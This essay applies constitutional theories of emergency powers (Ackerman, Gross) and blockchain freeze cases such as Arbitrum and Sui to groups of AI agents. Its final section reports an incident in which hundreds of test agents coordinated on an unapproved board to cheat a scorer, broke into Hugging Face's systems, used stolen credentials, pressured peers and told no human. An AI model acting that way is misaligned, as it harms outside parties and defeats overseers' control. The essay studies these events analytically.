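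In Ackerman's proposal, the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks if it isn't. The emergency would then end unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. After that, under what he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator", extending it would take 60% of the vote for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later renewal.

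The rising thresholds give ever smaller minorities the power to end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to affect the government's conduct from the beginning, because it will later need its opponents' support. Politicians must also ask at each vote whether the emergency is still necessary. Legislators who voted for it when people were frightened can later vote to end it without seeming weak.

The payment service could let one agent block the route for a minute, which should be long enough for a vote. Keeping it blocked for the next ten minutes would take four of the seven agents' votes. After that, the threshold would rise to 60%, 70% and then 80%, or five, five and six votes. The three agents that originally favoured blocking the route couldn't keep it blocked past the first minute by themselves.

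However, the escalator might end a necessary block. If the attack continues and each agent independently has an 80% chance of recognising it at each vote, six or more will agree in only 57.7% of votes. The agents may have only an ambiguous log to judge by, whereas a legislature that meets every two months can see whether bombs are still going off. The service would need to decide whether missing the last threshold should fully reopen the route or only trigger a milder measure, such as slowing it.

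The escalator could also let an emergency last too long. Ackerman relies on modern societies being too divided for 80% to support an emergency for long, but seven copies of one model may not be divided. If they share a false belief that the attack is still going on, they can unanimously renew the block forever. The agents in Emergence World that amended their constitution because of a forged warning would have met any of Ackerman's thresholds if they had stayed unanimous. For such a group, a time limit that only a person can extend is a better safeguard than requiring a larger majority.

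Ackerman anticipates the objection that a ready-made emergency procedure will tempt officials to use it for ordinary problems. He also considers the alternative of leaving emergencies to the courts, as in *Korematsu*, the 1944 Supreme Court decision that upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans. Judges deferred to the government during the emergency, and lawyers and politicians spent decades repudiating the result. He thinks such slow correction fails if attacks come every few years, because each permissive decision becomes a precedent for the next. A payment service may face suspicious traffic every week, so it has an even stronger reason to set its procedure in advance. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge's 2004 reply to Ackerman, warns against all talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger.

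Governments can also keep emergency powers after letting the emergency end. *Permanent Emergency* describes how France's parliament converted several emergency measures into permanent law in 2017, just before they expired, including warrantless restrictions on people's movement. An engineer might similarly add a temporary block to the payment service's normal settings after the third attack in a month. To prevent this, any such change should go through the full ordinary procedure for permanent changes, as if the temporary block had never existed. Elem and Talmon describe a different problem in Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it.

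### Breaking the rule and admitting it

The legal scholar Oren Gross fears that any legal emergency power will gradually become normal. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argued that it may be better for officials to break the law openly when they believe a crisis leaves no alternative. As Ackerman summarises the proposal, the officials would admit what they had done, and the public would decide whether to ratify it. If the public refused, the officials could face legal consequences. The law would stay the same, so the next official couldn't point to it as permission.

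Abraham Lincoln's conduct in the American Civil War partly fits this pattern. He suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, and asked Congress whether every other law should go unexecuted so that one law would not be violated. He also said he trusted that Congress would ratify what he had done. Ackerman objects that retroactive approval isn't enough and that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more panic to keep their power. Gross would presumably answer that the risk of punishment deters them.

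That deterrent is the part that applies least well to AI agents. A company can shut an agent down or retrain it, but it isn't clear that either prospect would deter the agent as prison might deter an official. The company or its engineers could be liable instead, which would give them a reason to prevent unauthorised overrides. They would have to build the controls beforehand, since they aren't present when the agent decides.

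If an agent openly announces its violation, other agents may copy it, as in Check Point's experiment. The agent should therefore report the violation to the people who will review its decision, and the software should keep the report from other agents unless they need it to respond to the attack.

Gross's model also requires that agents be able to break the rules. If the service enforces permissions in software, as the evidence on conformity supports, no agent can act illegally for the greater good, even in the rare case where it alone is right and every authorised route has failed. Some companies use a "break-glass" permission, which lets somebody exceed their normal access in an emergency but sets off an alarm and a review. The review resembles Gross's after-the-fact judgement, but the permission is a legal power with a trigger and a scope, so it belongs with Ackerman's approach. For agents,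 this seems the safer choice, because a designer can't limit a permission that an agent gives itself.

### Consent, fair procedure and good results

Ratification can show that people approve of an override, but approval is only one reason to call a decision legitimate. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) surveys the main theories of legitimacy while asking whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately govern people. The payment agents are a far more modest case, but whether a lone agent's block is legitimate still depends on which of these theories is used.

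Consent is the simplest basis for an emergency leader's authority. If the six other agents' instructions require them to accept such a leader, the leader has something like their prior agreement, though really the company agreed for them. Customers may have accepted terms of service that mention emergency blocks, but few will have read them, and a customer with rent due that day can't easily switch to another service. Fiduciary theory compares an authority to a trustee, who must serve the interests of the people it acts for under an arrangement that can be revoked. Those people don't have to have chosen the trustee.

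Other theories judge a decision by how it was made. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that legitimate laws must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on institutions that treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. By these standards, a customer whose payment was blocked could reasonably ask for an explanation, an appeal, and evidence that the block didn't fall on one group of people without reason. John Rawls instead requires reasons that citizens can understand and reasonably accept.

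Joseph Raz's "service conception" judges an authority mainly by its results. An authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Drivers have reason to avoid a flooded road, for example, so they may do better by obeying a police officer who knows where the floods are than by deciding for themselves. An agent that reliably recognised attacks could have a similar claim to authority. Raz's test concerns reliability over many decisions, so a single lucky block or honest mistake wouldn't determine whether the agent met it.

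David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority, and he calls the mistake of assuming it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to make the patient eat it. Philip Pettit argues that power can be objectionable even when nobody misuses it. If an agent can close any customer's account at will, and customers have no effective way to challenge it, they are at its mercy even if it never closes one. By Pettit's standard, permission to act alone in an emergency needs to be justified whether or not an agent ever uses it.

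Even a legitimate decision can create a duty to compensate the people it harms. For example, if an elected leader follows every rule but still blocks honest customers all afternoon, those customers may be owed compensation even though the leader was entitled to act.

### Whether agreement among AI agents confers authority

When all seven agents vote to block a route, their agreement might bind the people who run the service, or it might only be advice that those people can reject. Researchers have written more about each view than about the disagreement between them.

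Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, come closest to treating AI systems as holders of authority. They argue that some advanced systems are no longer just tools through which people exercise power, because these systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and make trades with little human involvement. The article therefore treats them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and calls for checks and balances among all four. But it doesn't attribute personhood to them, and its claim is about how much power they have, which doesn't by itself give them a right to decide.

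A better argument for the group's authority starts from Raz. Suppose the group catches 99.5% of attacks within seconds, while the engineer on duty needs ten minutes and often guesses wrong. The service does worse if the engineer reconsiders every decision than if he obeys the group. If he treated the vote only as advice, the company would lose the speed and accuracy it built the group to provide. Central banks and courts also make binding decisions without a public vote on each one, so decision-makers don't always have to be elected to have authority.

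The reply is that these examples depend on someone else's control. Rost notes that delegation to a central bank works because the legislature can monitor it, assess its performance and take the power back. Raz likewise limits his argument to cases where people can still judge the authority's record. The engineer may have excellent reason to follow the group most of the time, but that reason comes from the group's record and the company's instructions, and would disappear if the record worsened or the instructions changed. As the table on false alarms showed, a record earned by independent agents wouldn't last if they all began to make the same mistakes.

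The sceptics can also point to copying. A company can turn a lost vote into a won one by starting eight more copies of an agent that favours blocking, without changing the evidence or anybody's interests. In a human election, votes count equally because each voter is a person with a claim to equal treatment. If an extra copy brings neither new information nor a new claim, it is hard to see how its vote could add authority. Someone who believes that AI agents have morally important interests might resist this argument, but would still need to explain why copying an agent should multiply its political power.

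Defenders of the group's authority can answer that many binding votes don't depend on equality. A company's shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and its directors can bind it because its founding documents give them that power. The payment agents' vote could be binding for a similar reason. This is a good answer, but it implies that the authority comes from the people who wrote the rules, and that those people may decide how many copies get a vote.

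The two views still differ on what a human operator may do when he disagrees with a unanimous group. If the vote is only evidence, he may overrule it whenever he has better evidence, such as a phone call from the shop that is holding the sale. If the vote has authority, he must use whatever procedure exists for reversing it, just as a finance minister can't ignore a central bank's interest rate. Giving the vote authority protects customers from an operator who is panicking or has taken a bribe. But the company could get the same protection by requiring a second person to approve any reversal, without giving the agents authority over people.

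The question is harder when the agents belong to different companies. If seven companies each supply one agent to a shared payment network, no single owner has told all seven to obey a majority. A majority vote may still bind a company that agreed to follow such votes in its contract to join the network. Without such a contract, the seventh company learns from a six-to-one vote that six other agents report an attack, but it has no obvious duty to close its own route.

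Within a single company, a dissenting agent should obey an ordinary vote on both views, since an agent that follows its own judgement whenever it feels sure brings back the unilateralist's curse. The views differ if the other six vote to conceal a mistaken block from the company. An agent whose duty is to the group would need a special exception to report them. But if the vote mattered only because it served the people who set it up, the agent should tell those people and needs no exception to do so.

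## The record of emergency overrides in blockchain governance

Time limits and later ratification seem sensible in principle, and blockchains offer some evidence of how they work in practice. Many blockchain communities vote on changes to their software, and many have also built emergency overrides into it. When someone uses an override to stop a theft, the ledger usually records the time, so researchers can compare the speed of the response with the speed of the theft.

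The deciders in this record were mainly people: developers, company staff, council members and holders of voting tokens. The figures for speed may therefore not apply to AI agents. But the conflict between a few who can act immediately and a larger group with the right to decide should be much the same.

### Where people intervened

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents that occurred between 2016 and 2026. Ten were collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, and another 94 were cases such as phishing and fraud by a project's own developers. An emergency override could not have prevented the losses in either group. It could have helped in the remaining 601 incidents, which caused losses of $9.6 billion.

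People intervened in 130 of those 601 cases, or about 22%. But those 130 cases account for $7.5 billion, or 78% of the losses, so overrides are mostly a response to big thefts. Smaller projects may have had no override mechanism, or may have noticed the theft too late to use one.

Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon say that the losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few huge events account for most of the total. They report a p-value below 0.001, which would normally count against the fit, but the losses are clearly concentrated whatever the exact distribution. An emergency override may therefore be worth having even if it fails in ten small incidents and works in one enormous one.

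### Keyholders, councils and votes

The table groups the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon could verify by who held trigger authority.

| Trigger authority | Cases | Time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The success scores don't establish that slower is better. Each case has its own score, and the five votes scored 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%. The 73% is Sui, where the operators had frozen $162 million of the stolen $220 million, or 74%, before anyone voted, so the vote's score seems to reflect the freeze. On Gnosis Chain, which scored 100%, a freeze also came first, and a vote about a month later approved the recovery of $9.4 million. Another of the votes didn't concern a theft. The lending system MakerDAO was responding to a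 fall in USDC, a digital dollar, below its normal price.

The three groups also face different situations. Keyholders usually act during an attack, when some of the money has already gone. Communities tend to vote when there is still something to recover. In March 2023, for example, an attacker drained $197 million from Euler Finance, which had no mechanism that anyone could use to halt it immediately, and the company recovered funds by negotiating. Elem and Talmon reasonably don't count this as a vote. If they had counted it as a vote that scored zero, the average for votes would have fallen from 87.8% to 73.2%.

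The comparison between keyholders and councils is a little better, but nine council cases are too few to settle it. Elem and Talmon call councils the "sweet spot", though the councils may have had easier cases.

The response times also exclude any delay in detection, because they are measured from the first credible alert. In 2022 it took six days for anyone to detect a $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. Better monitoring would have saved far more time there than choosing a different keyholder.

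Narrow overrides did at least as well as broad ones. Those aimed at an account or a single feature had an average success of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for those that stopped a whole application or network. Half of the broad overrides scored 10% or less, far below their average. Elem and Talmon had no direct measure of harm to bystanders, so they used the breadth of the override as a stand-in.

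A narrow emergency freeze can also miss part of the attack. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze an attacker's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds were lost. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker could still sign approvals that let an unfrozen address move the money. A payment service would make the same mistake if it froze an account but left its standing authorisations in force.

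After somebody created counterfeit tokens on the Flow network in December 2025, its operators halted everything, then identified the accounts involved and restricted only 1,060, fewer than one in 10,000. The payment agents could likewise stop the whole route for a minute, then reopen it to everyone except the few accounts behind the suspicious traffic.

### What a brake costs when nobody uses it

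A brake has a cost even if nobody ever pulls it, because users have to trust whoever holds it. Elem and Talmon include this in a formula for choosing between arrangements:

expected cost(*m*) = *C*(*m*) + Σ Pr(*h*) · (*T*(*m*) · *D*(*h*) + *B*(*m*)), summed over every type of attack *h*

Here *m* is the arrangement, such as a council, and *C* is its standing cost. Pr(*h*) is the probability of an attack of type *h*, *T* is the time needed to contain it, and *D* is the damage it does per hour. *B* is the disruption from using the brake, and it enters the formula once, however long the pause lasts.

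Suppose there is one type of attack, it has a 5% chance of happening, and using the brake costs $1 million in disruption. The other figures are also invented, and all costs are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Standing cost | Hours to contain | Expected cost at 2 an hour | Expected cost at 20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Council | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
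| Vote | 0.05 | 72 | 7.3 | 72.1 |

At $2 million of damage an hour, the council's cost in millions of dollars is 0.2 + 0.05 × (1.25 × 2 + 1) = 0.375. The council is the cheapest option at that rate, but the keyholders become cheaper than the council above about $5.3 million an hour and are the cheapest option at $20 million. A three-day vote is cheapest only if the attack does less than about $42,000 of damage an hour.

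The formula assumes that losses continue until somebody stops them, but an attacker can't take more than the project holds. If the project holds $10 million and the attacker takes $20 million an hour, the money is gone after half an hour, just as the keyholders act. The expected cost is then 0.95 with keyholders, 0.75 with a council, 0.6 with a vote and 0.5 with no brake. A faster brake is therefore worth having only if it can stop the attacker before the money is gone.

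Elem and Talmon recommend using keyholders or a council against attacks that finish within a single block of transactions, but people who take 30 minutes to respond can't stop such an attack. Only a check made beforehand can. They describe one such system, from the company Phylax, which simulates each transaction and drops it if it would break a rule the project wrote in advance. They credit this approach with zero false positives, which is true only in the sense that the software applies the rule exactly, since a badly written rule would still block honest users.

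The vote does very badly in the table because it takes 72 hours. If seven payment agents could vote in one minute, and the other figures stayed the same, the expected cost of a vote would be about 0.10 at the lower rate of damage and 0.12 at the higher one, well below the alternatives. So most of the case for giving a few people the keys is that human voting is slow. This assumes that the agents recognise the attack when they vote, which they may not if they share an error.

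The formula also counts disruption only when there is a real attack. If the keyholders used the emergency stop by mistake in 10% of quiet periods, that would add nearly 0.1 to their calculated loss, enough to matter at the lower rate of damage.

The standing cost is the hardest part to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it as the project's market value, times a discount for the type of brake, times (1 − *s*), where *s* is the community's average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. They used software to score 271 online posts, and the average was +0.028, which is neutral. Posts about recovering funds averaged +0.236 and posts about emergency pauses averaged −0.128, so people seem to view recovering funds more favorably than the power that makes it possible. The scores are some evidence about perceived legitimacy, but they don't show that approval lowers the standing cost, because the formula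 assumes that it does. Elem and Talmon say that such variables are best treated as aids to thinking.

One way to reduce the ongoing downside of an emergency power is to let it expire. In the second version of the trading system Balancer, the power to pause some pools of money lasted only for a fixed period. When an attacker found a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause the pools still within that period but not the older ones, where the exploit succeeded. Balancer had limited the period in which anyone could declare an emergency, whereas Ackerman's limits apply to how long an emergency lasts. Elem and Talmon suggest letting a power like Balancer's lapse only after the code has passed set security tests.

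StakeWise, a service caught up in the same attack, recovered $20.7 million when a group of seven keyholders cancelled stolen tokens in the attacker's account and reissued them. The team then started a vote to give up the power to do this. Giving it up may reassure users, but it leaves the project with less protection against the next attack.

### Ethereum's fork in 2016

The best-known override in blockchain history took more than a month. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. In June 2016 an attacker found a flaw in the program and began moving out its ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. During that time, developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that would move the ether to where investors could claim refunds.

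There was no binding vote. An informal poll of ether holders favoured the change, but those who took part held only a small share of all ether. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to the new version, a step known as a hard fork. Those who refused kept running the old one, which survives as Ethereum Classic. Elem and Talmon classify this as a decision by the whole community, though people settled it by choosing which software to run.

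Opponents objected that Ethereum had promised a ledger nobody could rewrite. They argued that investors had agreed to be bound by the fund's program, and that the attacker had only done what the program allowed. They also argued that if a majority could undo this transaction because it disliked the result, no transaction was safe. Supporters could reply that hardly anyone had knowingly agreed to the flaw, and that a promise never to correct a theft isn't obviously worth keeping.

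The better reply is that the fork let dissenters opt out. Anyone who rejected it could stay on the old ledger, where their holdings were intact, so the majority didn't force them to accept its decision. Staying had a drawback, since most users and developers had moved to the other ledger. Dissenters still had more choice than the losing side has in most votes, and more than the payment service's customers would have, because a customer who objects to a block can't keep using a copy of the service in which it never happened.

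The delay built into the fund's rules mattered as much as the fork. Without it, the attacker could have sold the ether before anyone had agreed on a response. A payment service could add a similar delay by holding large payments to new accounts for an hour. The ordinary procedure would then have time to deal with some attacks that would otherwise be emergencies.

### A freeze and then a vote on Sui

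On Sui, the operators' freeze held the stolen money in place, as the waiting period had on Ethereum, but couldn't return it. Returning it required an upgrade that would move the money without the thief's signature. Cetus, the exchange that had lost the money, called for a vote on the plan. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. After 90.9% of the stake had voted in favour, the recovered money went to an account that needed four of six signatures, with keys held by Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

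The obvious objection is that the technology lets operators refuse anyone's transactions, not just a thief's. The later vote was about returning the money, so it doesn't show how many people would have given operators the power to freeze accounts if asked beforehand. Votes were also weighted by stake, so the largest holders had the most say.

In the operators' defence, the freeze affected only two addresses and left the money where it was. The step that would be hard to undo was left for the vote. By the same principle, sending money abroad would require agreement from more of the payment agents than slowing the route would.

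Members of a blockchain community can care a great deal about whether the community agreed to a freezing power in advance. The exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and reported that 16 had active functions for freezing funds and that 19 more could add them with small changes. It described the function on one of them, VeChain, as hidden. VeChain replied that its operators enforce a blocklist that the community had approved by vote in December 2019, after a theft. Elem and Talmon point out that two emergency powers can have the same scope and still differ in who authorised them.

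### Arbitrum's Security Council

Holders of ARB tokens govern Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, by vote. Arbitrum also has a twelve-member Security Council for emergencies, and any nine members can change the network's core software immediately.

On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from a service called Kelp and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, at 11:26 pm New York time on 20 April, according to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The official notice, the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the date as 21 April, probably because it uses UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York.

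According to the notice, the council froze the thief's ether by changing the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. It added a function that could send an instruction as if it came from somebody else's address, used it to move the ether to a holding address, and then restored the original program, all in one indivisible step. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

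The council acted about two days after the theft, much later than the typical council in Elem and Talmon's data. It spent some of that time on what Griff Green, a member, called "countless hours of debates" about technical, practical, ethical and political questions, as Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, said the council had first leaned towards doing nothing, according to index.vn. The nine votes in favour were exactly the number required, so the other three members may not have needed to sign, though Bitcoinist takes the count as a sign of how divided the council was.

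Many users on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, but some of them were also worried. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address. Others asked the council to publish the conditions under which it may use this power, who may request its use, and how soon a vote must follow. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, called the decision surprising and perhaps controversial.

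A defender replied on the forum that the council had acted within a narrow scope and left the release of the money to a vote. The freeze touched only one address, but the power behind it was broad, because nine people who can rewrite the network's core software can do almost anything to it. This freeze would rank at the level of a single account on Elem and Talmon's scale, but the standing risk comes from everything the council could have done. Similarly, if a payment agent uses an administrator's password to freeze one customer's account, the company should judge the arrangement by everything the password allows.

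### Easy to freeze, slow to release

The council used the same method again in October. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Analysts call the theft the largest in the history of cryptocurrency, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the council moved 8,426 ether and 74.56 million ARB to a holding address at 00:08 UTC the next day. The council took about two days to act in April and at most a day in October. By then it already had a method and a precedent, which help in catching thieves but are also what critics of the first freeze were worried about.

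Releasing the money takes much longer. Binance asked for it on 5 November. The timetable in 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) allows a week for discussion, a week for a preliminary poll, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 days of waiting. Binance estimated 49 days in all. The vote needs a quorum of half the delegated tokens, with a minimum of 150 million. Support had reached 160.6 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), and voting was due to close on 4 December.

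Nine people could freeze the assets in a day, but releasing them takes seven weeks and well over a hundred million votes. If turnout had been low, the assets would have stayed frozen even if nearly everyone who voted wanted to return them. The payment service's 60% rule also shifts the burden to those who want to undo the action, because the lone agent's block stays in place unless five others vote to lift it.

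The frozen ARB tokens are votes, and they amount to almost half of the minimum quorum. Leaving them with the thief would have been absurd, but the council's action changed who could vote on what happened next. A group of agents needs a rule for such changes. Suppose an override suspends two of the seven payment agents and ratifying it takes 60%. If the threshold still counts all seven, the remaining five must be unanimous. If it counts only the five, three are enough, and an agent could win a ratification vote by suspending its opponents first.

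Even a successful vote may not settle the matter, because Arbitrum's voters can't extinguish the claims of people outside their network. A court in Abu Dhabi issued an order on 18 November covering assets from the hack, and the proposal forbids delivery while a court order prevents it. Binance must also hand the assets over if a court decides they belong to somebody else.

Binance also promised to cover, without limit, the council members' legal costs and liabilities from the freeze or the release. This weakens the deterrent Gross relied on, the risk of punishment for an official who breaks the rules. But twelve individuals facing unlimited liability might never freeze anything. A promise made afterward by the party that benefits from the freeze is a bad way to balance these risks, because council members may come to expect such promises from rich victims but not from poor ones. It would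 be better for the network to decide in advance which honest mistakes it will cover.

Some emergency powers require no vote. Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* reports that on 1 December an administrator of the digital dollar USD1 moved $27.8 million out of a frozen address linked to the same hack. The administrator didn't need the holder's consent, and the blockchain records don't show whether a court had approved the transfer.

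### Emergencies without a theft

Arbitrum's council also uses its powers for urgent repairs. In October 2025 it fixed a software bug in just over two hours, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A repair in May 2026 took about 66 hours, according to the foundation's notice from that month, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The same council, with the same powers, took more than 30 times as long for the second repair, so the median response time across councils is a poor guide to any particular emergency.

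Both notices say that no funds were ever at risk, but the council still bypassed a vote, plausibly for secrecy. A public vote on a repair reveals the flaw to attackers weeks before anyone fixes it. The flaw in May was also in the governance software itself, and a community may not want to rely on a broken voting system. Fast voting by AI agents wouldn't solve either problem. If one of the seven payment agents is hacked, a vote on how to fix the flaw reveals its location to the attacker.

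The council could start using "urgent repairs" to make ordinary changes without a vote. It can reduce this risk by publishing the details afterwards, as it did in these cases, and by letting voters reverse the repair once secrecy is no longer needed.

### Cardano's unwritten emergency rules

Cardano has detailed rules for voting but relies on informal coordination in emergencies. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* lists what its community would have to settle before creating an emergency committee: when to delegate power to it, how much its mere existence would reduce trust, how broad its powers should be for each kind of threat, and how the ordinary procedure should later ratify or reverse its actions.

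An emergency override has to last at least as long as the procedure that reviews it, so slow voting requires long overrides. Cardano counts votes every five days, and a vote typically runs for three to six of these periods, or 15 to 30 days. If a freeze on stolen money expired after a week, the thief would get the money back before the vote ended. Cardano could shorten the vote for emergency freezes, or let another body renew the freeze until the vote ends. A group of agents that can vote in seconds doesn't need long overrides, and could let them expire within minutes.

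Ratification may also depend on fewer people than it appears to. In March 2026, holders had delegated only about 15.7% of Cardano's currency, ADA, for voting. The 20 largest representatives held 63.6% of that voting power, just short of the 67% that most decisions require. Holders can switch representatives at no cost, but about 94% of them did not switch during an eleven-month period, so a representative who approved a bad override would probably keep most of their votes.

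Cardano's constitution is another obstacle, because it includes a principle against censoring or delaying transactions, and an emergency freeze does both. The community might have to amend the constitution first, which takes 67% of the representatives' voting power, 51% of the operators' and the approval of a separate constitutional committee.

### Where AI agents could fit in

Software already detects some emergencies. In the Balancer attack, the team paused its pools after a monitoring service called Hypernative detected the theft. Liqwid, a lending service, lets its core team stop part of the system with a single signature, within 5 to 15 minutes, if its price data fail. An AI agent able to sign alone could respond in seconds, but one false alarm would be enough to stop that part of the system. Liqwid also has a separate group of guardians, four of whom must sign to pause a market. Giving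 an agent one of those signatures would speed up the response without letting it act alone.

Agents could also vote. Anyone who holds ADA can register as a Cardano representative by filing a certificate and locking up 500 ADA, worth about $80 in July 2026. Neither step reveals whether a person or an AI agent controls the account. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* proposes simulations in which some voters reason with language models, which could show how such voters behave before they control real money.

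Copying an agent wouldn't give it more voting power among these representatives, because votes count in proportion to the ADA behind them. But if thousands of holders delegated to agents built on one model, one forged warning could still swing much of the vote. On an emergency committee that gave each member one vote, as Cardano's constitutional committee does, seven copies of one agent would in effect be a single keyholder, with the same ongoing drawbacks.

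## Deployed agents: a real incident and the rules on stopping them

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of one AI model acted together without authorisation from any committee or vote. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. About 1,200 of them came into contact on an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models.

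The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model run with reduced safeguards. Agents that serve customers may behave better. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adding the instructions and software from the company's public product could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of test.

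### Joining an attack without a vote

Each agent had to retrieve a secret code from a program by using one specified flaw. Some of these tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the codes by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would reject a code obtained in the wrong way.

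OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their codes and received full marks, but they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Many copies of one model had read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion, and they spread the mistake to newcomers by talking to each other.

Some agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about the scorer. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from them, another repeated it and posted the method, and hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in without anyone calling a vote. METR counted 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. That figure doesn't show how a typical agent would behave, because most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board, and many of those that did were looking for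 ways to cheat.

The agents elected no leaders and seem to have followed whichever of them had useful knowledge. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to the most active organiser of the cheating, because that agent had the same task and much more computing budget left. While it was active, the organiser sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. In the attack itself, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers took a leading role.

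METR had AI agents classify the reasons for joining that 100 of the attackers gave during the busiest hour. Of the 100 attackers, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 mentioned another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

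One agent acknowledged the attack was outside its task but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few agents were this explicit, though stated reasons probably understate conformity, as they did in Check Point's experiment. But agents with the same goal would all have had a reason to act on news of a successful break-in, even if they had no tendency to copy each other. The two explanations are hard to separate using the transcripts.

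### Holds, vetoes and countdowns

The agents never voted on the attack, but they did invent rules for working together. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It recalled that a third agent had once waited and then made an emergency replacement. So it announced a countdown, received no veto, and put its copy in place. The owner later thanked it for taking over.

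This was a small emergency override, with a precedent, advance notice and something like ratification. It was also part of a scheme to cheat, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had agreed to be bound by the agents' decisions.

The same customs sometimes provided no real check. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Such a short silence shows only that nobody was reading the board at that moment. Another agent had started to treat the board as the body that decides what is allowed. It saw no holds on some stolen credentials and concluded that it was free to see what they opened.

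OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right than the first to approve the attack. The message only sounded official, and the deadline left little time to consider who had sent it.

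Agents also ignored each other's requests to pause and overwrote each other's work. After one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. But a signature only proves which agent sent an order, not whether that agent had the authority to give it.

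### Agents that refused

Some agents did object. METR found one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that withdrew. Another wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to. In the clearest case of group restraint, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one obeyed. Meanwhile, the board as a whole was moving towards breaking into a company.

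No agent is known to have told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Their reasons for not doing so included that it wasn't their task and that they had no way to report. Some instead raised the alarm on the message board, where the attackers were the ones reading. The agents that refused to take part therefore did little to stop the rest.

The group also pressed its members to make sacrifices. Some experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task, so organisers recruited agents that were running out of budget or believed they had already spoiled their chances. When one agent tried to delay, it was told that its test could save hundreds of others and that it should keep its promise. It decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm it did. In Check Point's experiment, by contrast, open persuasion made an agent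 less likely to break a rule. Appeals to promises and the common good may work better when agents already see themselves as a team, but a few transcripts aren't enough evidence to establish that.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This may make the agents' reasoning look more principled, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

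### Who stopped them

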